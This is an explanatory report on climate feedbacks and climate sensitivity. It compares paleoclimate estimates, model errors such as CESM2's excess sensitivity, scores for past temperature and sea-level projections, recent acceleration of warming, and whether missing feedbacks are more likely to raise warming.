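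Treating all values of f from 0 to 1 as equally probable isn't neutral either, because it implies a 20% chance of more than 6 °C. Annan and Hargreaves instead started from a survey of experts, updated it with satellite data and got a 90% range of 1.2 to 3.6 °C. When they gave very high sensitivities much more weight at the start, the range widened only to 1.3 to 4.2 °C. Their upper limits now look too low, partly because the pattern effect can distort estimates from a short satellite record. But they were right that some of the highest probabilities of extreme warming came more from the starting assumption than from the data.

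### Why warming this century is less lopsided

The skewed distributions above describe long-run warming. Baker and Roe (2009), in *The Shape of Things to Come*, treat the heat that the oceans are still absorbing as a temporary dampening feedback, which delays and reduces the rise in temperature. In its simplest form, it adds a number k to the bottom of the formula:

warming so far = 1.2 / (1 − f + k)

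The IPCC's best estimate of the transient response is 1.8 °C. To get this from a feedback factor of 0.6, k must be about 0.27. The table compares the results with k the same throughout.

| Feedback factor | Long-run warming | Warming when carbon dioxide has just doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 °C | 1.6 °C |
| 0.6 | 3.0 °C | 1.8 °C |
| 0.7 | 4.0 °C | 2.1 °C |
| 0.8 | 6.0 °C | 2.6 °C |

Raising the feedback factor from 0.6 to 0.8 doubles the long-run warming but increases the transient warming by less than half. The average transient warming for factors of 0.5 and 0.7 is about 0.04 °C above the value at 0.6, compared with 0.2 °C in the long run. Even a feedback factor of 1 would bring only 4.5 °C of warming by this point. These figures are rough because k is uncertain and shrinks as the deep ocean warms.

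Ocean heat uptake also limits how much warming a missed amplifying feedback can add this century. A feedback factor of 0.05 adds about 0.15 °C to the transient response, compared with 0.43 °C in the long run. Torn and Harte did not allow for this difference. They suggested that carbon feedbacks could raise the IPCC's highest projection for 2100 by a third, from 5.8 to 7.7 °C, the same proportion as the rise from 4.5 to 6.0 °C in their long-run range. With ocean heat uptake included, the same feedback would raise the projection to about 6.7 °C, and less if the carbon took centuries to be released.

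Very high climate sensitivities therefore matter mostly for later centuries, which also makes them hard to rule out. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier, 2025) simulates future measurements of temperature and ocean heat under a middle emissions scenario to see how quickly scientists could learn the true climate sensitivity. If it is really 3 °C, measurements up to 2050 would shrink the width of the 90% range for warming in 2100 from 1.6 °C to about 0.5 °C.

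Scientists could also estimate the transient response to within 1.5% by 2100, whether it was high or low. Climate sensitivity, which measures long-run warming, would take longer to estimate precisely. If it were about 5 °C, the 90% range would still be 2.9 °C wide at the end of the century, because most of the extra warming would come from the slow response of the deep ocean and would not yet have appeared.

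## What do past climates show about feedbacks that models lack?

When Earth entered or left an ice age, every feedback acted, including any that modellers have overlooked. If researchers know how much the energy balance and the temperature changed, they can work out the combined strength of the feedbacks without listing them. Hansen, Sato and colleagues rely on past climates in *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023) because nobody knows whether models include every important feedback.

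Climate sensitivity excludes feedbacks from ice sheets and the carbon cycle, so researchers usually count the growth of ice sheets and the fall in greenhouse gases as forcings, although both were partly responses to cooling. The temperature change then shows the combined effect of fast feedbacks such as clouds, water vapour and sea ice, but not of carbon feedbacks.

The evidence is also indirect. Ice cores contain ancient air, but only from the past million years or so, when carbon dioxide ranged between about 180 and 280 parts per million (Zeebe 2011, *Where are you heading Earth?*). For earlier, warmer periods, scientists infer carbon dioxide levels from sediments and fossils. The continents and ice sheets were different, and most changes were slower than today's. During a burst of warming 56 million years ago, carbon probably entered the air at about a tenth of the rate at which people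 now emit it, according to an article by UNSW, an Australian university.

### The last ice age

Hansen and colleagues compared the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, with the stable climate of 7,000 years ago. In both periods, Earth's energy gains and losses must have matched to within 0.1 watts per square metre over a millennium, because a larger imbalance would have caused changes in temperature or sea level that did not happen.

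They estimate that the ice age was 7 °C colder. Lower greenhouse gas levels contributed 2.25 watts per square metre of forcing. Ice sheets, changed vegetation and land exposed by lower seas contributed 3.5. Hence:

7 / (2.25 + 3.5) = 1.2 °C per watt per square metre

Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre, so this gives a climate sensitivity of 4.8 °C, with a 95% range of 3.6 to 6.0 °C. A similar comparison for the previous ice age gives about 5.4 °C, but the temperature of that period is less well known. Hansen's earlier calculation by the same method, in *Paleoclimate Implications for Human-Made Climate Change* (2011), gave only 3 ± 0.5 °C.

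The newer figure relies on better estimates of how cold the ice age was. An influential early reconstruction of ocean temperatures assumed that tiny marine organisms always live in water of the same temperature. When Hansen's team put those temperatures into a climate model in the 1980s, the simulated planet lost 2.1 watts per square metre more than it absorbed, an imbalance the real planet could not have sustained for thousands of years. The organisms had probably adapted to colder water. Newer reconstructions use the chemistry of their remains instead and show more cooling.

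Cooper and colleagues estimated a much lower sensitivity in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*. Their central estimate from the ice age alone was 2.4 °C, with a 66% range of 1.7 to 3.5 °C and a 90% range of 1.4 to 5.0 °C. Matthew Osman, who led the reconstruction that showed 7 °C of cooling, is an author of both studies.

The table compares their inputs, with forcings in watts per square metre. Cooper and colleagues took their forcings from the 2020 assessment by Sherwood and colleagues.

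| | Hansen and colleagues | Cooper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Global cooling | 7 °C | 6 °C |
| Lower greenhouse gas levels | 2.25 | 3.1 |
| Ice sheets, exposed land and vegetation | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Extra dust in the air | Treated as a feedback | 1.0 |
| Total forcing | 5.75 | 8.4 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the forcing. With the larger forcing, even 7 °C of cooling implies a sensitivity of only 3.3 °C, and 6 °C of cooling implies a little under 3 °C. Hansen and colleagues leave out dust because they consider it a fast feedback, like clouds. But their result applies to the future only if a warmer world keeps losing dust at the rate it did when the ice age ended. Cooper and colleagues say scientists still need to settle how to count dust and vegetation.

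They also corrected for where the planet cooled. The huge northern ice sheets chilled the North Pacific and North Atlantic especially strongly, and low clouds spread over the colder water and reflected more sunlight. A doubling of carbon dioxide does not concentrate its effect there, so the climate responds less strongly to it than it did to the ice-age forcing. This lowered the most likely sensitivity from 3.3 to 2.0 °C. (The central estimate of 2.4 °C is higher because the range is lopsided.)

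To make the correction, they ran five atmosphere models using four reconstructions of ice-age sea temperatures, though they ran only two of the models with all four. The correction had the same sign in every model and for every reconstruction, but it still depends on how the models simulate clouds, which is the least certain part of the calculation.

Other work supports a figure below 4.8 °C. Zhu and Poulsen tested the direct calculation on CESM1.2, an American climate model whose sensitivity they knew. The result was about 25% too high because the calculation left out slow changes in the ocean. Correcting an error of that size would lower 4.8 °C to 3.8 °C. *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse* (2024) reports that feedbacks in the ice age differed from today's in a way that also lowers the upper limit on sensitivity. That result comes from a single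 model, CESM2, which simulates an ice age that is far too cold.

When Cooper and colleagues combined their ice-age result with other evidence, their central estimate was 2.9 °C, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 4.1 °C. The central estimate is only 0.2 °C lower than that of Sherwood and colleagues, though the upper limit is 0.6 °C lower. The ice-age evidence therefore gives little sign that models as a group lack a large fast feedback, whether amplifying or damping, unless Hansen and colleagues are right about the forcing.

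### Warmth near the poles

The early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, was about 14 °C warmer than the pre-industrial climate, with carbon dioxide near 1,500 parts per million, according to *Simulation of the Eocene hothouse climate using CESM2* (Zhu, 2023). Continental interiors rarely froze, even in winter.

Older models could not reproduce this. In *Built for stability* (Valdes, 2011), a typical simulation roughly matches the evidence in the tropics but is more than 20 °C too cold in places near the poles. One older model came close to the real pattern only with almost 4,500 parts per million of carbon dioxide, while later estimates put the true level between 1,170 and 2,490. These mismatches looked like strong evidence of a missing amplifying feedback.

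Newer models match the evidence from the Eocene much more closely. *DeepMIP* (Lunt, Bragg and colleagues, 2021) compared eight models that used the same Eocene continents and vegetation. Three matched the evidence for global temperature, carbon dioxide and the temperature difference between the tropics and the poles. The different geography and vegetation, and the absence of ice sheets, accounted for 3 to 5 °C of the warmth, so attributing all of it to carbon dioxide will overestimate climate sensitivity.

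Some evidence still suggests that models underestimate warming at the poles. UNSW reports that in simulations by Katrin Meissner, Steven Sherwood and their teams, very high carbon dioxide produced high-altitude clouds that most models simulate poorly. These clouds warmed high latitudes by as much as 7 °C, but would raise the global average much less. *Persistent high latitude amplification of the Pacific Ocean* (2022) compares models with ocean temperatures over the past 10 million years. Most models reproduced the extra warming at middle and high latitudes, but the more sensitive ones came closer to the actual amount.

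Feedbacks also seem to have been stronger in the hottest periods. *Proxy evidence for state-dependence of climate sensitivity in the Eocene greenhouse* (2020) found that sensitivity was higher in the early Eocene and fell as the planet cooled, probably because of changes in clouds. A model could therefore have the right sensitivity today and still underestimate warming at much higher temperatures. But the uncertainty in Eocene carbon dioxide is about one doubling, so the size of that error can't be estimated precisely from this evidence.

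### A model that was too sensitive

CESM2, the successor to CESM1.2, erred in the opposite direction, simulating an Eocene at least 6 °C warmer than geological evidence indicates, according to UCAR's *Simulation of past climate shows recent models may be too sensitive* (2020). In the simulation, tropical land exceeded 55 °C, too hot for photosynthesis, yet fossils show that rainforests grew there. CESM2 has a climate sensitivity of 5.3 °C, compared with 4.2 °C for CESM1.2, which had simulated the period well.

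The same model also made the ice age too cold. *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (2021) found that it simulated more than 11 °C of cooling, compared with 6 or 7 °C in recent reconstructions. An exaggerated amplifying feedback would cause both errors, because it increases cooling as well as warming. NCAR, which developed the model, attributes the excess cooling to clouds and calls the model's high sensitivity unrealistic on its page *CESM2 Last Glacial Maximum Simulation*.

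Researchers traced the problem to the formulas for cloud droplets and ice. They removed an inappropriate limit on the number of ice crystals and made the model calculate cloud changes at shorter intervals. These changes increased the ice in the clouds and weakened the amplifying cloud feedback. The corrected version has a sensitivity of about 4 °C and simulates 20th-century warming well. In this case, comparison with past climates showed that a model was projecting too much warming.

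### Carbon dioxide over the last thousand years

To test carbon feedbacks, scientists need to know how much carbon dioxide rises when the planet warms. Torn and Harte measured this over the ice ages. *Ensemble reconstruction constraints on the global carbon cycle sensitivity to climate* (Frank, Esper and colleagues, 2010) instead uses the years 1050 to 1800, which show how the carbon cycle responds over decades to centuries.

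The Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 0.4 °C between the late 11th century and the early 17th. Carbon dioxide also fell, by more than 9 parts per million in one ice core but less than 5 in another. To allow for such disagreements, Frank and colleagues combined nine temperature reconstructions with three ice cores, varied the period and the smoothing, and calculated almost 230,000 estimates.

The median estimate was 7.7 parts per million of carbon dioxide per degree, and 80% of the estimates fell between 1.7 and 21.4. This result makes the 40 or more suggested by earlier studies very unlikely. Torn and Harte's formula converts 7.7 to a feedback factor of 0.034, which would raise long-run warming from 3.0 to 3.3 °C, whereas 40 would have raised it to 5.3 °C.

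In ten models that include the carbon cycle, each degree of warming added 2.1 to 15.6 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air, with an average of 8.5. Evidence from the last millennium made a value in the lower half of that range 1.6 times as likely as one in the upper half. The carbon feedback therefore amplifies warming, but this evidence gives no sign that the models had badly underestimated it.

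The result is less certain than the number of estimates suggests. The average was 4.3 for the years before 1550 and 16.1 afterwards, mainly because of a single dip in carbon dioxide around 1600. Changes in ocean circulation, land use or the ice itself might have contributed to that dip.

The period was also cooler than today, so it can't show what happens when ground that stayed frozen throughout begins to thaw. The 2026 estimate for permafrost, including fire, was 63 billion tonnes of carbon per degree of warming. If half of that carbon stayed in the air, it would add about 15 parts per million per degree, twice the median that Frank and colleagues found for the whole carbon cycle. They warn that thresholds and releases from peatlands could change the result.

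### Feedbacks that take thousands of years

Estimates of Earth system sensitivity, which includes slow responses such as shrinking ice sheets and spreading forests, are much higher than estimates of climate sensitivity. *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) concluded that slow feedbacks double the warming expected from fast feedbacks alone, from 3 °C to 6 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide. Judd and colleagues (2024) reconstructed global temperature over the past 485 million years and found about 8 °C of warming per doubling.

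Hansen and colleagues calculate that today's greenhouse gases, which have about the same forcing as doubled carbon dioxide, would eventually warm the planet by 10 °C, or by 8 °C if air pollution stayed at its present level. They stress that this would happen only if the gases stayed at today's levels for a very long time, and that a rapid end to emissions would prevent most of the warming.

These figures can't simply replace climate sensitivity in a forecast for 2100:

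- **Ice sheets are slow.** Most of their effect on warming would come after this century.
- **Less ice is left to melt.** About two-thirds of the ice that existed at the peak of the last ice age has already gone, so the feedback from ice sheets is now weaker than it was then.
- **Other things changed too.** Over hundreds of millions of years, continents moved and plants evolved, so the 8 °C is not purely an effect of carbon dioxide.

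Hansen and colleagues argue that slow feedbacks might act faster in future because today's forcing is growing much more quickly than it did during the ice ages, when gradual changes in Earth's orbit set the pace. They also infer that the planet was nearly free of ice when carbon dioxide was about 450 parts per million, and take this as a sign that ice sheets in models respond too slowly. If they are right, missing ice-sheet processes would raise sea level sooner, but the evidence from past climates doesn't show how much these processes would add to warming by 2100.

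### Are models too stable?

Valdes argues that complex climate models resist abrupt change more than the real climate does. He examined four past events, and in two of them the models could not simulate the climate before the change. They could not reproduce the warmth that preceded the burst of warming 56 million years ago, or the green Sahara that dried out about 5,500 years ago.

The other two kinds of event took place during the last ice age. The Atlantic circulation that carries heat north seems to have collapsed six times as fresh water poured in from melting ice. Modellers could reproduce a collapse by adding about a million cubic metres of fresh water per second, but the real flow was only a tenth or a fifth of that. With a realistic flow, the simulated circulation usually weakened by only about 30%. Greenland also warmed abruptly about 25 times, by up to 8 °C within a few decades.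 Modellers had to add meltwater for thousands of years longer than the evidence supports to simulate the last of these warmings.

Pitman and Stouffer (2006), in *Abrupt change in climate and climate models*, had been more optimistic, and called the simulation of ocean-driven changes encouraging. Later work partly supports them. Malmierca-Vallet and Sime (2023), in *Dansgaard–Oeschger events in climate models*, found that several models, but not all, now produce abrupt glacial warmings without an external trigger. They could not tell whether models in general are too stable, because 16 of the 40 glacial simulations they examined covered less than 2,000 years, which may be too short for the warmings to appear.

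*The Impact of CO2 and Climate State on Whether Dansgaard–Oeschger Type Oscillations* (Malmierca-Vallet, Sime, Valdes and colleagues, 2024) examined three models that do produce these warmings. All three did so when carbon dioxide was between roughly 185 and 230 parts per million, close to the levels at which the real events were most frequent. But Greenland warmed by only 3.5 °C in two of the models and 6.7 °C in the third, while ice cores indicate 5 to 16.5 °C. Carbon dioxide is now far above that range, so these events are not a direct guide to the future.

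Models that are too stable could miss sudden changes, but those changes might not add to global warming. For example, a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would cool much of the Northern Hemisphere. Valdes's evidence is therefore a stronger reason to expect regional surprises than to raise the forecast for global temperature.

A model can lack a threshold without anyone noticing, as happened with the drying of the Sahara. Hopcroft and Valdes (2021), in *Paleoclimate-conditioning reveals a North Africa land–atmosphere tipping point*, adjusted uncertain settings in a model to fit the climate of 6,000 years ago. The model then produced an abrupt drying of the Sahara that it had previously lacked, at close to the right time. *North African humid periods over the past 800,000 years* (2023) explains that the most important change was to how rising air in storm clouds mixes with the air around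 it. That change did not worsen the simulation of today's climate, so modellers who tested only against the present would have had little reason to make it.

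## Have past climate projections been too low or too high?

Global temperature projections published since 1970 have been fairly accurate, with some too high and others too low. Sea level projections have more often been too low. In the past 15 years or so, the planet has warmed faster than older models projected, but it is too early to say how much of the extra speed will last.

Old projections are a useful test because their makers could not adjust the models to fit what happened next.

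### How to score an old projection

A temperature projection can be wrong because people emitted more or less than the modellers assumed, or because the climate responded differently to those emissions. Only an error in the response is evidence about feedbacks. Suppose a model projected 1.0 °C of warming from 2 watts per square metre of extra forcing, but forcing rose by 1.6 watts per square metre and the planet warmed by 0.8 °C. The projection was 25% too high, but the model's response of 0.5 °C per watt per square metre was correct.

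In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared old projections with observations in two ways. They first compared the warming over time, then the warming per unit of forcing, which they expressed as a transient response:

implied transient response = 3.7 × warming / increase in forcing

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. The study used five temperature records and 1,000 estimates of how much the real forcing had changed. To allow for natural variability and measurement error, it counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% range for the difference between the two included zero.

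The method assumes that temperature keeps pace with forcing, which fails if forcing changes abruptly or levels off. It also compares modeled air temperature everywhere with observations that use water temperature over the oceans. Water warms a little more slowly than air, so the models look about 7% too warm.

### Seventeen projections

The study scored 14 projections from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and one from each of the IPCC's first three reports. It compared each with observations from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended.

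| Comparison | Consistent | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming per unit of forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

Three of the seven misses in the first row are scenarios from one 1988 paper by James Hansen and colleagues. Two of them assumed deliberately extreme emissions, one high and one low, so they were bound to miss if actual emissions fell in between.

The middle scenario, which Hansen's team called the most plausible, projected about 54% too much warming. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons (a group of gases that includes old refrigerants). Adjusting for that difference (1.54 divided by 1.27) shows that the model warmed about 20% too much for a given amount of forcing, which is within the uncertainty. By January 2026 the gap in warming was smaller. RealClimate's *Model-Observation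 Comparisons* puts the scenario's trend since 1984 at 0.29 °C per decade, compared with 0.23 °C observed.

Only three projections failed the second comparison, and each failure has a likely explanation. A 1971 model had an unusually low climate sensitivity. A 1970 projection assumed that the oceans don't delay the atmosphere's response to forcing. The third was Hansen's low scenario, in which forcing levels off after 2000 while the planet is still warming in response to earlier forcing, so the ratio of warming to forcing is misleadingly high.

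The increase from 10 matches to 14 overstates the improvement, because the second comparison is easier to pass. Its margins are wider because scientists don't know the real forcing precisely. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 in both comparisons. One 1970 projection's score fell from 0.84 in the first comparison to 0.51 in the second, but the projection still counted as consistent.

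Some early projections were also right partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the way oceans delay warming, so they projected too much warming for a given forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, and the two errors offset each other.

Hausfather and colleagues found no evidence that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming. If climate scientists had missed large amplifying feedbacks that act within a few decades, most of these projections should have been too low.

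### Newer models and recent warming

The 2020 study stopped at 2017, before the latest run of record years. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, a December 2025 article by Zeke Hausfather, compares the last three rounds of CMIP with temperatures up to 2025. Each model range in the table covers the middle 90% of results.

| Models | Warming since 1970 | Recent warming |
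|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 (run around 2004) | About right | Observed warming since 2002–2004 is above the model range |
| CMIP5 (run around 2011) | About 10% too fast | Observed warming over the past 18 years is above the model range |
| CMIP6 (run around 2020) | About 23–25% too fast | Observed warming is close to the average or slightly above it |
| CMIP6 without the "hot" models | Similar to CMIP5 | Observed warming is within the model range |

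Modellers ran these experiments after most of the period since 1970 had already passed. The last column is closer to a real forecast for CMIP3 and CMIP5, and both of their projections there were too low.

That is the best evidence in the temperature record that projections have underestimated warming, but the comparison doesn't correct for differences in forcing, so falling air pollution could explain some of the gap. Short trends also depend heavily on natural variability. The planet warmed at about 0.4 °C per decade over the past 15 years, but that period began with a strong La Niña, which cools the planet, and ended soon after an El Niño, which warms it.

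Between 1998 and 2012 the planet seemed to warm more slowly than the models projected, and some people concluded that the models were too sensitive. Much of that gap came from natural variability and a change in how ships and buoys measured sea temperature, and it largely disappeared in the following years. The current gap between observations and CMIP5 is larger and in the opposite direction.

### Has warming sped up more than projected?

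The past four years have been the four warmest on record (WMO 2026, *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning*). The average for 2025 was 1.44 °C above pre-industrial levels (Borenstein 2026, *Scientists Call Near-Record Hot Year Warning Of A Shifting, Dangerous Climate*). Hausfather (2026, *State of the climate*) expects about 1.52 °C for 2026 and 1.7 °C for 2027, because an El Niño that will probably be the strongest on record is adding heat. Researchers can learn little about feedbacks from a single El Niño year, so they try to estimate the underlying trend.

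Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, tested whether the rate of global warming changed between 1970 and 2024. In the raw data, they could not show a change with 95% confidence. They then subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and the Sun, and found with more than 99% confidence that warming had sped up. In the adjusted data, the rate rose in 2013 or 2014 from about 0.2 °C per decade to between 0.34 and 0.42 °C per decade, depending on the temperature record.

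The result depends on how well the adjustment removes natural variability. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, calls the methods generally sound but points out that the tests ignore the uncertainty in this step. *Remarks on the acceleration of global warming* (2026) argues that adding variables to account for natural variability helps only if the information they provide outweighs the extra uncertainty.

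*The kinematics of global warming* (Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés, 2026) uses data up to August 2026 to estimate the current rate of warming in four ways. All four methods put the underlying warming at about 1.4 °C, but they give different rates.

| Assumption about the trend | Current warming rate (°C per decade) |
|---|---|
| Steady acceleration since 1970 | 0.28 |
| One sudden change of speed | 0.35 |
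| Speed changes gradually (preferred method) | 0.45 |
| Speed changes gradually (alternative method) | 0.50 |

The preferred method estimated the current rate of warming most accurately in tests on simulated data. It also found that warming had sped up over the past decade in all five temperature records. Without the adjustment for El Niño, volcanoes and the Sun, the estimated acceleration was about a third smaller, but still clearly above zero in four of the five records. The evidence that warming has accelerated therefore no longer depends entirely on the adjustment.

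Warming can speed up without exceeding projections. Lenssen found that the average trend in CMIP6 models, excluding the hot models, rises from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C per decade in 2013–2025. Foster and Rahmstorf also say that observations are within the range of model predictions.

The forcing has grown faster too. Foster and Rahmstorf cite an estimate that it rose by 0.4 watts per square metre per decade in 2000–2009 and by 0.6 in 2010–2019, mainly because air pollution fell. If warming kept pace with the forcing, a rate of 0.2 °C per decade would become 0.3 °C with no change in feedbacks. That would leave 0.05 °C per decade unexplained if the true rate is 0.35 °C, or 0.15 °C if it is 0.45 °C. The rest could come from natural variability that the adjustment missed, from forcing that grew faster than estimated, or from stronger feedbacks, and temperature records alone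 aren't enough to separate these.

In *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, Hansen argues that feedbacks are the main reason Earth now reflects less sunlight. He thinks lost sea ice and cleaner air contributed relatively little, so he attributes most of the change to clouds and concludes that climate sensitivity is at least 4 °C. But researchers still disagree about the effect of cleaner air, and some of the cloud changes may be a temporary result of the pattern of ocean warming.

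The warming rate may be higher than older models projected, but the temperature is close to what they projected. On average, CMIP3 and CMIP5 models pass 1.5 °C of warming around 2030. If the recent rate continues, the five temperature records in Foster and Rahmstorf pass it between 2026 and 2029.

### What a good score can't rule out

A missed feedback can be too small to detect in the temperature record and still matter later. The overlooked feedback in the earlier example, with a factor of 0.05, would eventually add 0.43 °C to the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, but less than 0.1 °C over the first degree of warming. The difference between air and water temperatures affects the comparison of projections with observations by a similar amount, and the uncertainty in forcing is much larger.

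Carbon feedbacks are even harder to detect. If thawing soil releases carbon dioxide, the second comparison counts the resulting rise in concentration as forcing, so a model without permafrost can still get a perfect score. Most of the old projections overestimated carbon dioxide levels, some by as much as 40 parts per million, which doesn't suggest a large missed source. But those errors reflect both human emissions and how much carbon the land and oceans absorbed, so they are weak evidence about carbon feedbacks.

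The planet has warmed by about 1.4 °C, mostly since 1970. That is enough to test only the combined effect of fast feedbacks, not to test slow feedbacks or show whether a forest or an ocean current has a threshold at 2 or 3 °C.

A mismatch between models and observations in one part of the climate can also be temporary. Arctic sea ice shrank faster than early models simulated, but newer models do better. RealClimate (2025) warns against concluding from any one discrepancy that climate models are fundamentally flawed.

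### Sea level and the ice that the IPCC left out

In 2007, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. That range left out any future increase in the speed of ice flowing from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Scientists knew the flow could speed up, but they couldn't yet model it and had too little research to base an estimate on. The IPCC acknowledged the omission and said faster flow could raise the top of the range by 10 to 20 centimetres.

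Later reports added rapid ice flow, and their sea level projections rose. For very high emissions, the likely range of sea level rise by 2100 went from 52 to 98 centimetres in the 2013 report to between 63 and 101 centimetres in the 2021 report. *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)* (Stefan, 2021) lists this increase and the high-end storyline among the main changes in that report.

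Observations confirmed that ice was the least reliable part of the projections. In 1996, the IPCC's most likely projection was that sea level would rise almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and it actually rose about 9, according to *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, a Tulane University news release about a study by Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues. But the projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. Since the total was only about 1 centimetre too low, the projection must have overestimated the other contributions by at least 1 centimetre.

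Those errors may not keep offsetting each other. Researchers in the 1990s knew little about how warm seawater can destabilize Antarctic ice from below, and Greenland's ice has flowed into the sea faster than they expected. The rate of sea level rise has doubled in 30 years. If the ice sheets' share of that rise keeps growing, a model that underestimates their contribution will increasingly underestimate the total, even though its projections looked accurate for the first 30 years.

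Projections that include faster ice flow have been more accurate so far. *A comparison between regional sea level projections and observations* (2026) tested the IPCC's 2013 projections against satellite measurements from 2007 to 2022. The projections were too high in some regions and too low in others. They tended to be too high for the part of sea level rise that comes from added water, such as melted ice.

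That short test doesn't settle how much sea level will rise by 2100. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) describes a paper warning that projections may be too low because ice sheet models still can't capture some processes. Scimex's *Sea-level likely to rise faster than we thought* reports a similar conclusion from a study that extrapolated past sea level rise. Extrapolation includes the effects of processes missing from models only if those processes have already begun, and it assumes that the past relationship will hold.

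Faster ice flow adds little to warming this century, so low sea level projections don't mean that temperature projections are also too low. But the 2007 range shows how leaving out a poorly understood process can bias a forecast. Scientists had good reason to think that faster ice flow would raise sea level, yet the headline range included no contribution from it. Climate models without permafrost carbon likewise set its emissions to zero.

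## Are missed feedbacks more likely to raise or lower warming?

Feedbacks known to be missing from climate projections are more likely to raise warming than to lower it. Most of the large ones, such as permafrost thaw, fire and wetland methane, release greenhouse gases. There is only weak evidence on whether feedbacks that nobody has identified yet would raise or lower warming.

Leaving out an amplifying feedback doesn't always make a forecast too low. Scientists fit many forecasts to the warming observed so far, so those forecasts include the effect of any feedback that helped cause that warming, even if nobody modelled the feedback. Scientists could also bias forecasts in either direction, by playing down alarming results or by publishing them more readily.

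### Counting the known feedbacks

In *Many risky feedback loops amplify the need for climate action*, Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2023) list 41 physical and biological feedbacks and classify 27 as amplifying, 7 as dampening and 7 as unclear. Since most of the feedbacks they found amplify warming, they think many unknown ones probably do too.

One weakness of this argument is that it counts feedbacks without weighing their strength. The count gives equal weight to the Planck response (the extra heat that a warmer planet sheds), a dampening feedback with a strength of 3.22 watts per square metre per °C, and to rising seas covering bright coastal land with darker water, an amplifying feedback with a strength of about 0.01. Ripple and colleagues found strengths in these units for only 13 of the 41 feedbacks, and they warn that some of the others may be negligible. CLICCS (2023), a climate research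 group in Hamburg, notes that people often overlook the Planck response, which is much stronger than the permafrost feedback. But every climate model includes the Planck response, so it can't offset anything the models have missed.

A count of missing feedbacks should leave out those that models already contain. Ripple and colleagues mark 19 of the 41 feedbacks as more likely to be at least partly included in some models. Removing those leaves 16 amplifying feedbacks, 4 dampening ones and 2 unclear ones. If the ones they consider exceptionally slow are also removed, the counts are 12, 3 and 2, so amplifying feedbacks still far outnumber dampening ones.

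The marks are only a rough guide, because they show which feedbacks appear in two IPCC overview figures. Most Earth system models leave out the gases that permafrost and wetlands release, though both are marked. Carbon dioxide fertilization is unmarked, although it is a standard part of such models.

The totals also depend on how the researchers divided up the list. Carbon lost from dying vegetation appears under four partly overlapping entries, which are forest dieback, insects, plant stress and desertification. The entry for faster freezing of thin sea ice combines three dampening feedbacks. Clouds count as one amplifying feedback, even though the IPCC's total for clouds includes a dampening effect from shrinking anvil clouds.

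The biggest problem is that the list can include only feedbacks somebody has studied. Ripple and colleagues searched two databases of research papers, followed some of their references, and asked more than twenty specialists to check the result. If researchers look harder for dangerous feedbacks than for reassuring ones, the list will contain too many amplifying feedbacks.

Suppose, as an invented example, that scientists have found 75% of all amplifying feedbacks but only 35% of dampening ones. There would then be 36 amplifying feedbacks, 27 known and 9 unknown, and 20 dampening feedbacks, 7 known and 13 unknown. Most of the unknown feedbacks would dampen warming, even though most of the known ones amplify it. If scientists had instead found 70% of the dampening feedbacks, only 3 of those would be unknown, and most of the unknown feedbacks would amplify warming. Nobody knows the real percentages,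 so the count of known feedbacks is weak evidence about the unknown ones.

The feedbacks that models are known to omit are better evidence. Cold or waterlogged ground has kept huge amounts of carbon from decaying, and warming releases some of it. Models also omit or simplify some effects that dampen warming, including parts of photosynthesis, but there is less evidence that these would change the temperature much. It is therefore fairly clear that the known omissions would add to warming overall, but not by how much.

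### What a calibrated forecast already includes

*The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways* (Kikstra, Nicholls and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IPCC used emulators to estimate warming for 1,202 emissions scenarios. The researchers calibrated the emulators to observed warming, complex models' projections and the IPCC's assessed ranges.

This calibration can capture the effect of a feedback that no model contains. Suppose the real feedback factor is 0.60, and 0.05 of it comes from a fast cloud process that scientists have missed. That process has already added to the observed warming. If researchers fit an emulator to good enough observations, they will still get about 0.60, because the fit depends on the total strength of the feedbacks, not their causes.

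The emulator then correctly gives 3.0 °C of long-run warming for doubled carbon dioxide. If someone later discovers the cloud process and adds its 0.05 to the feedback factor, the factor becomes 0.65 and the forecast rises to 3.4 °C. The new forecast is 0.4 °C too high because it counts the same feedback twice. To add the process correctly, researchers would have to fit the emulator to the observations again, which would lower its estimate of the other feedbacks.

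How much of a missed feedback to add therefore depends on how much of its effect is already in the observations.

| Missed feedback | Already in the observations? | Amount to add to a calibrated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fast response, such as a change in clouds | Mostly | Little or nothing |
| Gas release that has already begun, such as extra wetland methane | Partly | Only the growth after the calibration period |
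| Slow response, such as deep permafrost thaw | Barely | Nearly all of it |
| Response with a threshold that the climate hasn't crossed | No | All of it, multiplied by the chance of crossing the threshold |

Fast feedbacks can still cause errors if they change over time. For example, a forecast based only on recent decades would probably be too low because of the pattern effect.

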